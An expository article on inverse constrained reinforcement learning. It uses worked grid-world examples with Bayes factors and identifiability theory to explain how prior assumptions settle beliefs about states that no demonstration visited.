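# How prior assumptions about constraints determine beliefs about states that no demonstration visited

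## Learning what is forbidden from watching someone act

Constraint learning is the task of working out what an agent must avoid by watching another agent that already avoids it. The learner, usually a robot or a piece of software, is given the demonstrator's goal and recordings of its behaviour, but is not told which places or actions were off limits. The problem comes up mostly in robotics and automated driving, where people follow safety rules that nobody has written down exactly. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of merging onto a highway, where the gap a careful driver leaves depends on speed, traffic and weather. A programmer would struggle to put that gap into a formula, but recordings of careful drivers are much easier to get.

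The standard setting has only a few parts. A state is a situation the agent can be in, such as a position on a floor, and an action takes the agent from one state to another. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions from a start to a finish. A reward function attaches a number to each step, and the agent wants a high total. Added to this is a hidden set C of forbidden states. A constraint is a rule that forbids the states in C whatever reward they would bring, and a demonstration is a recorded trajectory of an agent that pursues the known reward while respecting C. (Many authors let C contain actions too, which changes little in the reasoning.)

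A constraint and a large penalty can both explain why an expert avoids a state, but they can lead to different behavior when rewards change. Liu and colleagues describe a shortest path worth 10 that runs through some state and a second path, worth 9, that avoids it. An expert always takes the second path. A learner could explain this by forbidding the state, or by subtracting, say, 1.5 from the reward for entering it, which lowers the shortest path's value to 8.5. If the second path's value then falls to 8, the learner with the penalty goes through the state because 8.5 is more than 8, while the learner with the constraint still avoids it.

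### Why a detour is evidence

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recorded 16 volunteers walking to a fixed goal around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into cells one foot square and gave their program the paths but not the obstacle's location. They had already used other walks, across the empty floor, to learn a reward that favours short distances. The program had to infer which cells the walkers could not enter.

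An observer can infer what is forbidden by comparing the reward a demonstrator earned with the reward available elsewhere. Avoiding a cell is weak evidence that it is forbidden, because any single walk misses most of a room. But if a walker who wants a short path takes a long one, a forbidden region would explain the detour. If the demonstrator never errs, every trajectory that would have earned more must contain at least one forbidden state, or the demonstrator would have taken it. Any state on such a trajectory could be forbidden, except those the demonstrator entered. Glen Chou, Dmitry Berenson and Necmiye Ozay built a method on this reasoning in 2018. It samples trajectories that earn more than the demonstrated ones and looks for the constraint among the states that only the better trajectories visit.

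Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, apply this idea where the learner has no model of how the system moves. They fit such a model to the safe demonstrations, use it to generate nearby behaviour with higher reward, and train a neural network to treat that behaviour as forbidden, so they need no unsafe demonstrations. They combine this with a condition from optimisation theory: if a small change to a locally optimal trajectory would still raise the reward, some constraint must block that change. Both kinds of evidence are local, covering only states next to the demonstrated path or on a better path that the demonstrator did not take.

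### A model of an imperfect demonstrator

People do not walk optimally, so most work in machine learning replaces the strict inference with a probabilistic one. The usual model comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Of all the probability distributions over routes that match the observed behaviour, they chose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that builds in no further preference between routes. Under it, trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and probability rises exponentially with reward. Scobee and Sastry added the hidden constraints. Write ξ for a trajectory and R(ξ) for its total reward. Then:

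P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ stays out of C, and 0 otherwise

Z(C) = the sum of exp(R(ξ′)) over all trajectories ξ′ that C permits

Each trajectory ξ has weight exp(R(ξ)). The partition function Z(C) is the combined weight of every trajectory the demonstrator could have taken without breaking the rule, and the probability of a trajectory is its share of that total. If C grows by one state, every trajectory through that state drops out of the sum, so the total shrinks and the remaining trajectories take larger shares. The scale of the reward determines how careful the demonstrator is. A demonstrator whose rewards are all multiplied by a large number hardly ever errs, while one whose rewards are multiplied by zero acts at random.

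For example, a walker can reach a door in four steps straight across the middle of a room, or in six steps round the left or right side. Each step costs one unit of reward, so the straight route has weight exp(−4), about 0.0183, and each detour has weight exp(−6), about 0.0025. If nothing is forbidden, Z is about 0.0233 and the walker goes left with probability 0.11. If the middle is forbidden, Z falls to about 0.0050 and the probability of going left rises to one half. A single walk round the left is therefore about 4.7 times as probable if the middle is forbidden as if the whole room is open.

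The formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes, and is an approximation when transitions are random. It also assumes that every demonstration respects the constraint, so one careless walk across the middle gives probability zero to every C that contains the middle, however many detours came before it.

### Why many constraint sets fit

Now suppose that the right side of the room is forbidden as well as the middle. Only the left route remains, so its probability is 1. This larger set of constraints therefore makes a walk round the left twice as probable as the smaller set does, even though the right side may be allowed and the walker may simply have had to pick a side.

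In this model, adding an unvisited state to C always either removes trajectories from the sum Z(C) or leaves it unchanged, so the demonstrations become more probable or stay equally probable. Scobee and Sastry note that if the constraint set can be any set of states and actions, the best-fitting one always forbids everything the demonstrator did not do. Such a set is useless as a description of a room with one obstacle.

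Liu and colleagues call the problem ill-posed for this reason. They show three different forbidden regions on a small map, each of which is a valid explanation of the same curved path. Only the block in the central row accounts for the detour. Blocks along the top and bottom edges hardly affect what a sensible agent would do, so the path fits whether or not they are there. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from this ambiguity and defines the whole set of cost functions that would explain an expert's behaviour, whereas other papers pick out one.

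Behaviour would be even more ambiguous if the reward were unknown too. Ziebart and colleagues point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so behaviour alone cannot identify what someone wants. If both the reward and the constraints were unknown, a detour might reflect a forbidden floor or a preference for the left wall. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason methods in the field generally take the reward as given. C remains ambiguous even then.

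Researchers use conflicting conventions to decide what is forbidden where the demonstrations give no evidence. The common one is to look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 method by David Lindner and colleagues that does the opposite, counting behaviour as safe only if it amounts to a mixture of demonstrated behaviours. Both conventions are consistent with every demonstration. They differ on places and behaviour that the demonstrations leave out, so studying the recordings more closely won't show which is right.

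### Bayes' rule for constraint sets

A Bayesian treatment replaces the convention with a stated assumption. The prior, P(C), is the probability assigned to each constraint set before anyone has seen a demonstration. The posterior, P(C | D), is its probability once the demonstrations D are in. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(C | D) = P(D | C) × P(C) / P(D)

Here P(D | C), the likelihood, is the product of the maximum-entropy probabilities of the individual demonstrations. P(D) is the same for every C and only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. It drops out when one compares two constraint sets, C₁ and C₂, which gives the odds form:

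P(C₁ | D) / P(C₂ | D) = [P(C₁) / P(C₂)] × [P(D | C₁) / P(D | C₂)]

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the Bayes factor. If both sets permit all N demonstrations, the rewards of the demonstrated trajectories cancel, because they are the same under either set, and the Bayes factor reduces to (Z(C₂) / Z(C₁)) raised to the power N. It then depends only on the number of demonstrations and how much high-reward behaviour each set excludes, not on the details of the demonstrated paths.

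The Bayes factor for a single state is the probability of the demonstrations if the state is forbidden, divided by their probability if it is permitted, with the other forbidden states held fixed. A factor above 1 is evidence that the state is forbidden. The factor is zero if any demonstration visits the state.

Suppose three people in a row go round the left in the room with three routes. If the right side is permitted, the Bayes factor for the middle being forbidden is 4.7 cubed, or about 103. An observer who initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the middle was forbidden now puts it at 99 per cent, while one who started at 1 per cent has reached only 51 per cent. More walks round the left would bring their beliefs together, since the factor exceeds five million after ten.

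If the middle is forbidden, each walk round the left doubles the odds that the right is forbidden too, so three walks multiply those odds by 8. The first observer, who has the same even prior for the right side, ends up with an 89 per cent probability that it is forbidden, and the second ends up with 7 per cent. Both saw the same three walks and agree on how people walk, so the gap comes entirely from their prior assumptions. It is wider than the gap for the middle because the evidence about the right side is weaker.

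Similarly, with the real walkers, Scobee and Sastry's program found the central obstacle but did not mark every cell of it. Forbidding the marked cells already made the rest an unlikely place to walk, so forbidding the rest as well would have improved the fit very little. A more lenient threshold might have caught the remaining cells, but it would have risked adding to the program's three false alarms.

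### How the field came to the question

Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 which objectives a given control law could be optimising, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought this inverse problem into reinforcement learning in 2000. For years the unknown was almost always the reward. When Scobee and Sastry put constraints into the maximum-entropy model in 2019, they assumed a uniform prior over the candidate sets, which makes the most probable set the best-fitting one. They kept that set small by adding constraints one at a time and stopping early. Some Bayesian work on constraints appeared in 2019 and 2020, but later papers build on *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar computed a probability distribution over constraints. They gave a fuller account in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They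 wanted the full distribution so that a robot could act cautiously where it was unsure, or ask for more demonstrations, but according to Liu and colleagues, their prior was uninformative. The full distribution is also not always kept. According to *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the exact posterior has no closed form, so in practice it is replaced by a simpler distribution, whose mean is used as the answer.

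Liu and colleagues devote a section of their survey to the fact that demonstrations cover only part of the environment, and call the resulting uncertainty a critical problem for the field. The concern appears to be recent, since the six methods in their summary table that they class as designed for partial coverage all date from 2022 or later. They class the other 12 as designed for full coverage.

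Some newer systems rely explicitly on the prior. In *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025) teach a robot which objects to keep apart, such as a cup of water and a laptop. Their evidence of how people behave is seven short videos of someone moving things round a table. For the many pairs of objects that never appear in the videos, the system uses a prior based on a language model's ratings of how dangerous pairs of everyday objects are. Chen and colleagues call this prior "the main driver for generalization".

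Seven videos cannot show every pair of objects, and sixteen walkers with the same goal will not visit most of a large floor. A robot that learns from these demonstrations will eventually have to decide whether it may enter states that none of them visited.

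## When a demonstration says nothing about a state

A demonstrator may never enter a cell because it is forbidden or because the demonstrator had no good reason to go there. To tell these apart, an observer has to consider how likely the demonstrator would have been to enter the cell if it had been permitted. In the maximum-entropy model, that probability exactly determines the strength of the evidence that the cell is forbidden.

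### How much an absence counts for

Take a constraint set C that permits all N demonstrations, and a cell c outside C that none of them enters. The Bayes factor for forbidding c as well is then:

(Z(C) / Z(C with c))^N

The trajectories through c drop out of the sum, and their share of Z(C) is the probability that a demonstrator bound only by C would pass through c on one trip. Call this probability p_c. What remains of the sum is Z(C with c) = (1 − p_c) × Z(C), so:

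Bayes factor for c = (1 − p_c)^(−N)

The probability that N independent trips all miss c is (1 − p_c)^N if c is permitted and 1 if it is forbidden. The Bayes factor in favor of c being forbidden is therefore 1/(1 − p_c)^N.

When p_c is small, the factor is close to exp(N × p_c), where N × p_c is the number of visits the observer should have expected if c were allowed. For a given N, seeing no visits is therefore weaker evidence when p_c is smaller. If the observer expected one visit and saw none, the odds that c is forbidden rise by a factor of about 2.7. If the observer expected only a hundredth of a visit, the odds rise by about 1 per cent.

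*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) derives the corresponding ratio for systems whose actions have random outcomes. The researchers tested it on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid world where each move had a one-in-ten chance of slipping in the wrong direction. Their program added constraints one at a time, and the first three made the demonstrations far more probable. After the fourth, the gains dropped off. The fifth was still a real constraint, but the sixth was a false one at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered. The program missed the real constraints further out, where p_c was close to zero, so forbidding those states would hardly have improved the fit.

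### Ten walks past six cells

Suppose that five routes lead to a goal. They pass through cells A, B, C, D and E, and their rewards are −4, −4, −5, −8 and −12 respectively. (Cell C is unrelated to the constraint set C.) A sixth cell, F, lies on no route. An observer records ten walks, all through B or C, so both cells must be permitted. The observer still has to form a belief about whether A, D, E and F are permitted.

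The routes through A and B each have weight exp(−4), or about 0.0183. The route through cell C has weight 0.0067, the one through D 0.00034 and the one through E 0.000006. The weights sum to 0.0437, so a walker free to go anywhere would pass through A on 42 per cent of walks. The probability that such a walker misses A ten times in a row is 0.58 to the power 10, or about 0.0044, which makes the Bayes factor about 228.

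With A forbidden, the total falls to 0.0254. The route through D then has a share of 1.3 per cent, and the route through E has a share of 0.024 per cent. Ten walks that miss both D and E give a factor of about 1.14 for D and 1.002 for E. F's share is zero, so its factor is exactly 1. These factors don't depend on how the ten walks divide between B and C.

To turn the factors into beliefs, suppose the observer started with a probability of 0.1 that each cell was forbidden, independently of the others. The prior odds are then 1 to 9. For A, the posterior odds are 228 to 9, or a probability of 0.96. The probabilities for the other three cells barely change. In the table, the chances of a visit and the factors for D, E and F are calculated on the assumption that A is forbidden.

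| Cell | Cost of its route | Chance of a visit per walk, if permitted | Bayes factor after ten walks | Posterior, from a prior of 0.1 | Walks needed for a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.42 | 228 | 0.96 | 5 |
| D | 8 | 0.013 | 1.14 | 0.11 | about 170 |
| E | 12 | 0.00024 | 1.002 | 0.10 | about 9,500 |
| F | no route | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | no number is enough |

More data helps with E, but at one walk a day the observer would need 26 years to reach a factor of 10. No number of walks would be enough for F.

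Whether one cell is permitted also affects the evidence about another. If A were permitted, D's factor would be 1.08 instead of 1.14, because many of the walkers would go to A and fewer would be expected at D.

The factor of 228 for A may be too high. The routes through A and B are equally good, so the result relies on walkers choosing afresh between them each time. Scobee and Sastry explicitly assume that demonstrations are independent, but people with habits violate that assumption. Suppose the ten walks came from two people who each chose a route once and kept to it, one through B and the other through cell C. The ten walks then amount to two observations, and A's factor drops to about 3 and its posterior probability to 0.25. Treating each recording as a separate observation can therefore greatly exaggerate the evidence, even about a cell on one of the best routes.

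### Unreachable, costly and hidden states

A state can have a p_c of zero, or nearly zero, for several reasons, which call for different kinds of further evidence.

F is unreachable because no trajectory from the start to the goal includes it. For reward learning, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) similarly proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even unlimited demonstrations from a noisy expert reveal nothing about the rewards of unreachable transitions. An observer's ignorance about F is harmless until someone opens a door that puts F on a route. Skalse and colleagues point out that if a learned reward is used where very different states are reachable, it will mostly depend on the algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its built-in preference for some answers over others. A constraint learner's prior would likewise determine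 whether it enters F.

E is reachable, but the route through it is three times as long as the shortest one. The model still gives that route some probability, so E's factor eventually grows. Liu and colleagues describe this as an assumption of bounded rationality, under which an expert may take any action that is not forbidden, however poor. The assumption is strong for a route this far from optimal. Plenty of people would never walk three times as far as they had to, and if the demonstrator is one of them, the demonstrations provide no more evidence about E than about F. The same difficulty arises with actions that a demonstrator would rarely choose anyway. In a simulated grid world, Scobee and Sastry's program did not infer that a certain diagonal move was forbidden, because a walker would almost never have made that move even if it were allowed.

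Changing the task is usually a better way to learn about E than recording more of the same walks. If another goal made the route through E as attractive as the one through A is now, five walks that avoided E would provide more evidence about E than 9,500 walks to the old goal.

Methods that infer constraints by looking for better alternatives to a demonstration ignore states that lower the reward. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, discard any alternative that does not raise the total reward, including the reward the agent could still collect afterwards. Such an alternative is no evidence of a constraint, because an optimal expert would have rejected it even without one. Applied strictly, this rule would support no conclusion about D or E, whereas the maximum-entropy model supports a very weak one.

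A state can also be hidden behind another forbidden state. Suppose the route through A then passes through another cell, A2, that lies on no other route. Forbidding either cell blocks the route, so the ten walks are strong evidence that at least one of them is forbidden, but not evidence of which one. With the same prior of 0.1 for each, the probability that each is forbidden rises to about 0.52. If the observer then learns for certain that A is forbidden, that fully explains the detour, and the probability for A2 returns to 0.1. Further walks to this goal would not change it, because no permitted route reaches A2.

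Safe, optimal demonstrations cannot prove that states deep inside an obstacle are forbidden, as Chou, Berenson and Ozay showed in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018). To prove that a state is forbidden, an observer needs a trajectory that is better than the demonstrated one and whose other states are all known to be safe. A trajectory that goes deep into an obstacle has to cross its outer part first, and the outer part alone could explain why the demonstrator did not take it. So if the agent moves at most Δx in one time step, only forbidden states within Δx of the obstacle's edge can be proved forbidden. If the trajectories are continuous, only the edge itself can.

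Demonstrations may not reveal even the edge of a forbidden region. When a walker who minimizes path length moves straight along a wall, they are already on the shortest path. Cutting through the wall would not shorten the walk, so an observer cannot infer from it that the wall is forbidden. Chou and colleagues found that their method could not confirm forbidden cells near long straight edges for this reason.

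They also counted how many possibilities remain in a small case, a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstration there are 2^25 possible forbidden sets, about 34 million. Four demonstrations reduce this to 256 if the observer uses only the fact that the visited cells are safe, and to 3 if the observer also uses the shorter routes that the demonstrator passed up. These three sets differ in two cells, at least one of which must be forbidden. Every shorter route that crosses one of these cells also crosses the other, so no task on this grid could separate the three sets.

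Safe demonstrations also can't show whether a rule forbids states from which a crash is inevitable, such as that of a fast car a metre from a tree. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that an expert's best behaviour is the same whether the rule forbids only the crash or also every such state. (The "tube" is the larger forbidden set.) Once hitting the tree is forbidden, no permitted trajectory passes through the states that lead inevitably to it, so p_c is zero for each of them.

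Which states are doomed depends on the vehicle. Qadri and colleagues simulated an agile car and a sluggish one driving around the same circular obstacle, and learned a constraint from about 200 demonstrations of each. The sluggish car has to start turning earlier, so the forbidden region learned from it was larger. An agile car that used this region would keep further from the obstacle than it needs to. Qadri and colleagues suggest recording demonstrations from several vehicles that handle differently and keeping only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. A state that is doomed for one vehicle may be safe for another, and a demonstration in which the second vehicle passes through that state can show that the state itself isn't forbidden.

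### How careful the demonstrator is assumed to be

All these numbers depend on how strongly the observer assumes that reward influences the walkers' choices. Many authors write the scale of the reward as a separate coefficient β, so that a trajectory's weight becomes exp(β × R(ξ)) and a larger β means a more careful demonstrator. The calculations above used β = 1. The next table shows the results for the same ten walks when the observer assumes β = 0.5 or β = 2. The factors for D and E are again calculated with A forbidden.

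| Assumed β | Factor for A | Factor for D | Factor for E | Walks needed for a factor of 10 on E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 2.2 | 1.11 | about 220 |
| 1 | 228 | 1.14 | 1.002 | about 9,500 |
| 2 | 553 | 1.003 | 1.000001 | about 23 million |

If the observer assumes walkers are more careless, the evidence about D gets stronger and the evidence about A gets slightly weaker. A careless walker would sometimes wander through D, so the absence of any such walk starts to look suspicious. Carelessness also spreads the walks over more routes, so their absence from A is slightly less striking. The value for F stays at exactly 1 throughout. Whether the walks provide some evidence about D or practically none therefore depends partly on what the observer assumes about people, before considering constraints at all.

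In practice, the designer usually picks β by hand. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods for learning rewards require this, and that a wrong value can bias the learning signal or lose it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating β is particularly harmful, and that it helps to infer β from the person's behaviour. Both results concern rewards. For constraints, an error in either direction can do damage, because an observer who overestimates β overlooks evidence about D, while one who underestimates it sees evidence that isn't there.

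For example, suppose that D is permitted, A is forbidden and the walkers have β = 1. The chance that fifty walks all miss D is slightly more than half. If they do, an observer who assumes β = 0.5 would calculate a factor of about 55 and, from a prior of 0.1, conclude with 86 per cent confidence that D is forbidden. The correct factor is 1.9, which gives a posterior of 18 per cent. A single walk through D would correct this error, but on average only about one walk in 76 passes through D.

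A reward learner has some protection against assuming the wrong β. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an expert whose β differs from the assumed one behaves exactly like an expert with the assumed β and a rescaled reward. More demonstrations will not remove the error, but the learner may still recover the reward correctly up to its scale. A constraint learner that takes the reward as given cannot rescale it, so the wrong β distorts the Bayes factors instead, and every further demonstration that does not visit the cell compounds the error.

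The observed walks contain some information about β. The route through cell C costs one unit more than the route through B, so the model predicts exp(β) walks through B for each walk through C. A seven-to-three split would give an estimate for β of about 0.85. But a six-to-four split gives 0.41, which makes D's factor 3.0, and an eight-to-two split gives 1.39, which makes it 1.03. Ten walks are too few to choose between these values. To account for this uncertainty in the posterior for D, an observer would have to average over β as well as over constraint sets.

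### Rules that suspect every unvisited state

Some methods don't use p_c. One common approach trains a classifier to distinguish the states an expert visits from those a learner visits while pursuing the same reward. The learner then has to avoid states the classifier marks as typical of the learner but not of the expert, and the process repeats. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses this procedure as the first stage of building a safety controller.

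Qadri and colleagues derived the score that an ideal classifier of this kind gives each state in the first round, when the learner has no constraints yet. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the learner's visit frequency to the expert's. It is infinite for any state that the learner visits, however rarely, and the expert never does.

Applied directly to the ten recorded walks, this rule gives A, D and E the same infinite score. None of the recorded walks passes through A or E, but an unconstrained learner passes through A on 42 per cent of its walks and through E on only 0.014 per cent. The Bayes factors were 228 for A and 1.002 for E. The score for F is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

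Qadri and colleagues avoid the problem in their theorem by assuming that the expert's true visit frequencies are known and that the expert sometimes visits each state that is neither forbidden nor doomed. A state with a visit frequency of zero must then be forbidden or doomed. They acknowledge that such coverage is hard to guarantee in practice, and recommend pooling demonstrations of many tasks. They attribute the classifier's errors in their experiment to the expert's limited coverage of some areas.

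The best-fitting constraint set would also forbid D and E, since both have factors above 1. A Bayesian observer with a prior of 0.1 that D is forbidden needs a factor above 9 to consider it more likely forbidden than not, and reaching that factor takes about 166 walks.

A more cautious type of classifier leaves most unvisited states unlabelled. Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Baiyu Peng and Aude Billard that first identifies reliably infeasible states, then trains a classifier on those and the demonstrated states. Chou and colleagues' program is more cautious still. It can test each grid cell by declaring it safe and checking whether any forbidden set still fits the demonstrations. If none does, the cell is guaranteed to be forbidden, provided the demonstrations and the grid meet the method's assumptions. In their experiments, the guaranteed region tended to be much smaller than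 the true forbidden region. To fill in the rest, they had to add a preference for forbidden regions in which neighbouring cells have the same status.

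## What exactly stays at the prior

Cell F lies on no route, so the ten walks are equally probable whether F is forbidden or permitted. The walks therefore can't change the probability that F is forbidden given the status of every other cell. Depending on the prior, though, they can change the overall probability for F a great deal. An observer who gave F a 10 per cent chance of being forbidden before the walks should still give it 10 per cent afterwards under some priors, but a very different figure under others.

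### Averaging over the other cells

Let S be a complete list of which cells other than F are forbidden, and let "F" in a formula mean that F is forbidden. The probability of the demonstrations D depends only on S, so Bayes' rule gives:

P(F and S | D) = P(D | S) × P(F | S) × P(S) / P(D) = P(F | S) × P(S | D)

Dividing both ends by P(S | D) shows that P(F | S, D) = P(F | S). The conditional prior for F is therefore also its conditional posterior, whatever the data. Summing over all the possible lists S gives the averaging identity:

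P(F | D) = the sum over S of P(F | S) × P(S | D)

The belief about F after the walks is a weighted average of F's prior probabilities conditional on the other cells' statuses. The demonstrations affect only the weights, which are the posterior probabilities of those statuses.

If F is independent of the other cells under the prior, every term in the average is 0.1, so the probability that F is forbidden stays at 0.10 however the weights shift. Suppose instead that F is next to A and that obstacles usually cover several cells. The observer thinks that if A is forbidden, F is forbidden with probability 0.7. To keep the overall prior for F at 0.1, the probability must be 0.033 if A is permitted. The ten walks raise the probability that A is forbidden to 0.96, so the probability for F rises to 0.7 × 0.96 + 0.033 × 0.04, or about 0.67.

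A third observer believes that the room contains one small obstacle, so F is almost certainly free if A is forbidden. If this observer gives F a 0.02 probability of being forbidden when A is, the probability that F is forbidden falls from 0.10 to 0.02. All three observers started with 0.1 for every cell, saw the same ten walks and now agree about A. They differ about F only because they made different assumptions about how the cells are related, which can't be seen in their starting probabilities for single cells.

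F's final probability also depends on which cell it is linked to. If the same link (0.7 and 0.033) tied F to B instead of A, the first walk through B would show that B is permitted, and F would drop to 0.033. If the link tied F to E, F would end at 0.1001, because the walks provide almost no evidence about E. The dependence might come from a kernel that correlates neighbouring cells, or from a feature that several cells share, such as wet ground. Only independence guarantees that F stays at its prior whatever the walks show.

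F has two Bayes factors. The first holds the other cells fixed and is exactly 1, which is why F counts as a state without evidence. The second averages over the other cells, and for an observer with the 0.7 link, it makes the ten walks about 19 times as probable if F is forbidden than if it is allowed. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, describe this effect in general terms: if two unknowns are dependent under the prior, averaging out the one that affects the data makes the data informative about the other. The factor of 19 combines evidence about A with an assumed link from A to F. It can never exceed 21, the ratio of 0.7 to 0.033, however many people walk past.

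### Parameters that no data can settle

Statisticians call two values of an unknown observationally equivalent if every possible dataset has the same probability under both, and they call the unknown non-identified if such values exist. The 64 possible constraint sets on the six cells form 32 pairs that differ only at F. F is non-identified because no number of walks to this goal can distinguish the two sets in a pair.

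A quantity is partially identified if unlimited data would narrow it down but not determine it. The number of forbidden cells in the room is an example. If endless walks showed that A was the only forbidden cell among A to E, the total would be either one or two. These two values are the identified set.

Dennis Lindley wrote in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach", since any proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to one) leads to a well-defined posterior. Joseph Kadane pointed out a few years later that identification is a property of the likelihood, so it is the same for Bayesians as for everyone else. Both were right. *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) explains that a Bayesian can always carry out the analysis with a proper prior, but there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the posterior will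 be identical to the prior.

San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, quote statisticians who had called identifiability a non-issue for Bayesians, arguing that a proper posterior lets them estimate every parameter well. It is hard to see how a posterior of 0.10 for F, though proper, estimates F well. San Martín and González say that all the learning is about what they call the minimal sufficient parameter, the smallest description of the unknowns that still fixes the probability of the data. In the room, this parameter is the status of cells A to E.

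In *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021) divide the prior the same way, into a revisable prior for the identified part and an unrevisable conditional prior for the rest. They warn that a difference between an unknown's prior and its posterior does not show that the unknown is identified. With the 0.7 link, F moved from 0.10 to 0.67 although it is non-identified. E is identified, because enough walks would settle it, but it hardly moved. A better test is to change the conditional prior and see whether the answer changes. Lowering the link from 0.7 to 0.5 takes F from 0.67 to 0.48 and leaves A unchanged.

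Florens and Simoni also mention local identification, where one unknown affects the data only for some values of another. The hidden cell A2 is an example, since its status matters to the walkers only if A is permitted.

### Why more walks do not wash the prior out

The logarithm of the posterior odds is the logarithm of the prior odds plus a contribution from each observation. In most statistical problems, these contributions accumulate while the prior term stays fixed, so the prior matters less and less, and people who start with different priors end up agreeing. For F, with the other cells held fixed, every walk contributes zero, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

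The table compares A with F as the walks accumulate, assuming nobody ever passes through A. The columns for F use a prior of 0.1 for A.

| Walks | A, from a prior of 0.1 | A, from a prior of 0.01 | F, if 0.7 when A is forbidden | F, if independent | F, if 0.02 when A is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
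| 20 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The two columns for A converge. The three columns for F start together and move apart, so here more data creates disagreement between observers who at first gave F the same probability. Each column settles at the conditional prior for the case where A is forbidden. Florens and Simoni prove the general result: as data accumulates, the posterior mean of any quantity converges to its prior mean given the identified parameter. (The convergence has probability one if the true state of the world is itself drawn from the prior, so the theorem offers no protection to an observer whose prior rules out the truth.)

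A sufficiently strong prior can appear to solve the problem. Florens and Simoni give an example in which an observer sees only the noisy sum of two unknown numbers. If the prior puts all its probability on the two numbers being equal, the data can identify both. They call this identification artificial. In the room, the equivalent would be a prior under which F always has the same status as A. The probability for F would then rise to 0.96 along with the probability for A, and eventually to certainty, but no walk could reveal that the assumption was false.

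Less extreme priors can identify something if there are infinitely many unknowns. Suppose that every cell of an endless floor is forbidden independently with the same unknown probability. Walkers react to the cells, not to this rate, so the rate doesn't affect the walks once the status of every cell is given. But an observer who learned the status of more and more cells could estimate the rate as closely as they liked from the share that were forbidden. Florens and Simoni prove results of this kind for models in which the unknown is a whole function or probability distribution. Their method identifies a parameter of the prior, which in this example is the rate. If 8 per cent of the cells turned out to be forbidden, the observer's probability that an unreachable cell is forbidden would settle at 0.08, but they still wouldn't know whether that particular cell was forbidden.

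### Reporting a set or a posterior

Since the conditional prior will never be revised, one option is to leave it out. Liao and Simoni (2013), in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*, show that a Bayesian can compute a posterior for the identified set without a prior on where the truth lies inside it. Tamer and Walker (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, extend this approach to economic models of choices between a few options. They put a prior only on the probability of each choice in given circumstances, which data can identify, and then work out which economic parameters are compatible with those probabilities. They prove that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates around the true identified set, so the influence of this prior fades as data accumulate. An observer in the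 room who used this approach would put a prior on cells A to E, report A as forbidden with probability 0.96, and list F as open.

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, reach much the same conclusion by using many priors. They combine a single prior for the identified part with every possible conditional prior for the rest, and report the lowest and highest posterior probabilities that result. The posterior probability that F is forbidden ranges from 0 to 1, while the probability that at least one of A and F is forbidden ranges only from 0.96 to 1, because that statement is true whenever A is forbidden.

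The set is worth reporting because a single posterior can exclude possibilities that the data do not. Suppose that someone walks through A. An observer with the 0.7 link then assigns a probability of 0.967 to F being permitted, and a 95 per cent credible set (a set of values with at least that much posterior probability) could contain only "permitted", even though the walks fit a forbidden F just as well. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, found the same thing for a broad class of models. In large samples, the Bayesian set of most probable values leaves out part of the estimated identified set, whereas a frequentist confidence set extends slightly beyond it.

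The argument for accepting a prior is that someone eventually has to act. If a new door puts F on a route, a robot must either enter F or stay out. Knowing only that the probability that F is forbidden lies between 0 and 1 doesn't help it weigh the risk against the time saved. A robot that prepares for the worst case would treat F and every other cell without evidence as certainly forbidden, which would rule out most of the floor in a large building. Chou and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in robotics, where the constraints they could guarantee covered too little of the true obstacle. People also often know something relevant, such as how large obstacles tend to be, and refusing to use it makes the answer unnecessarily vague.

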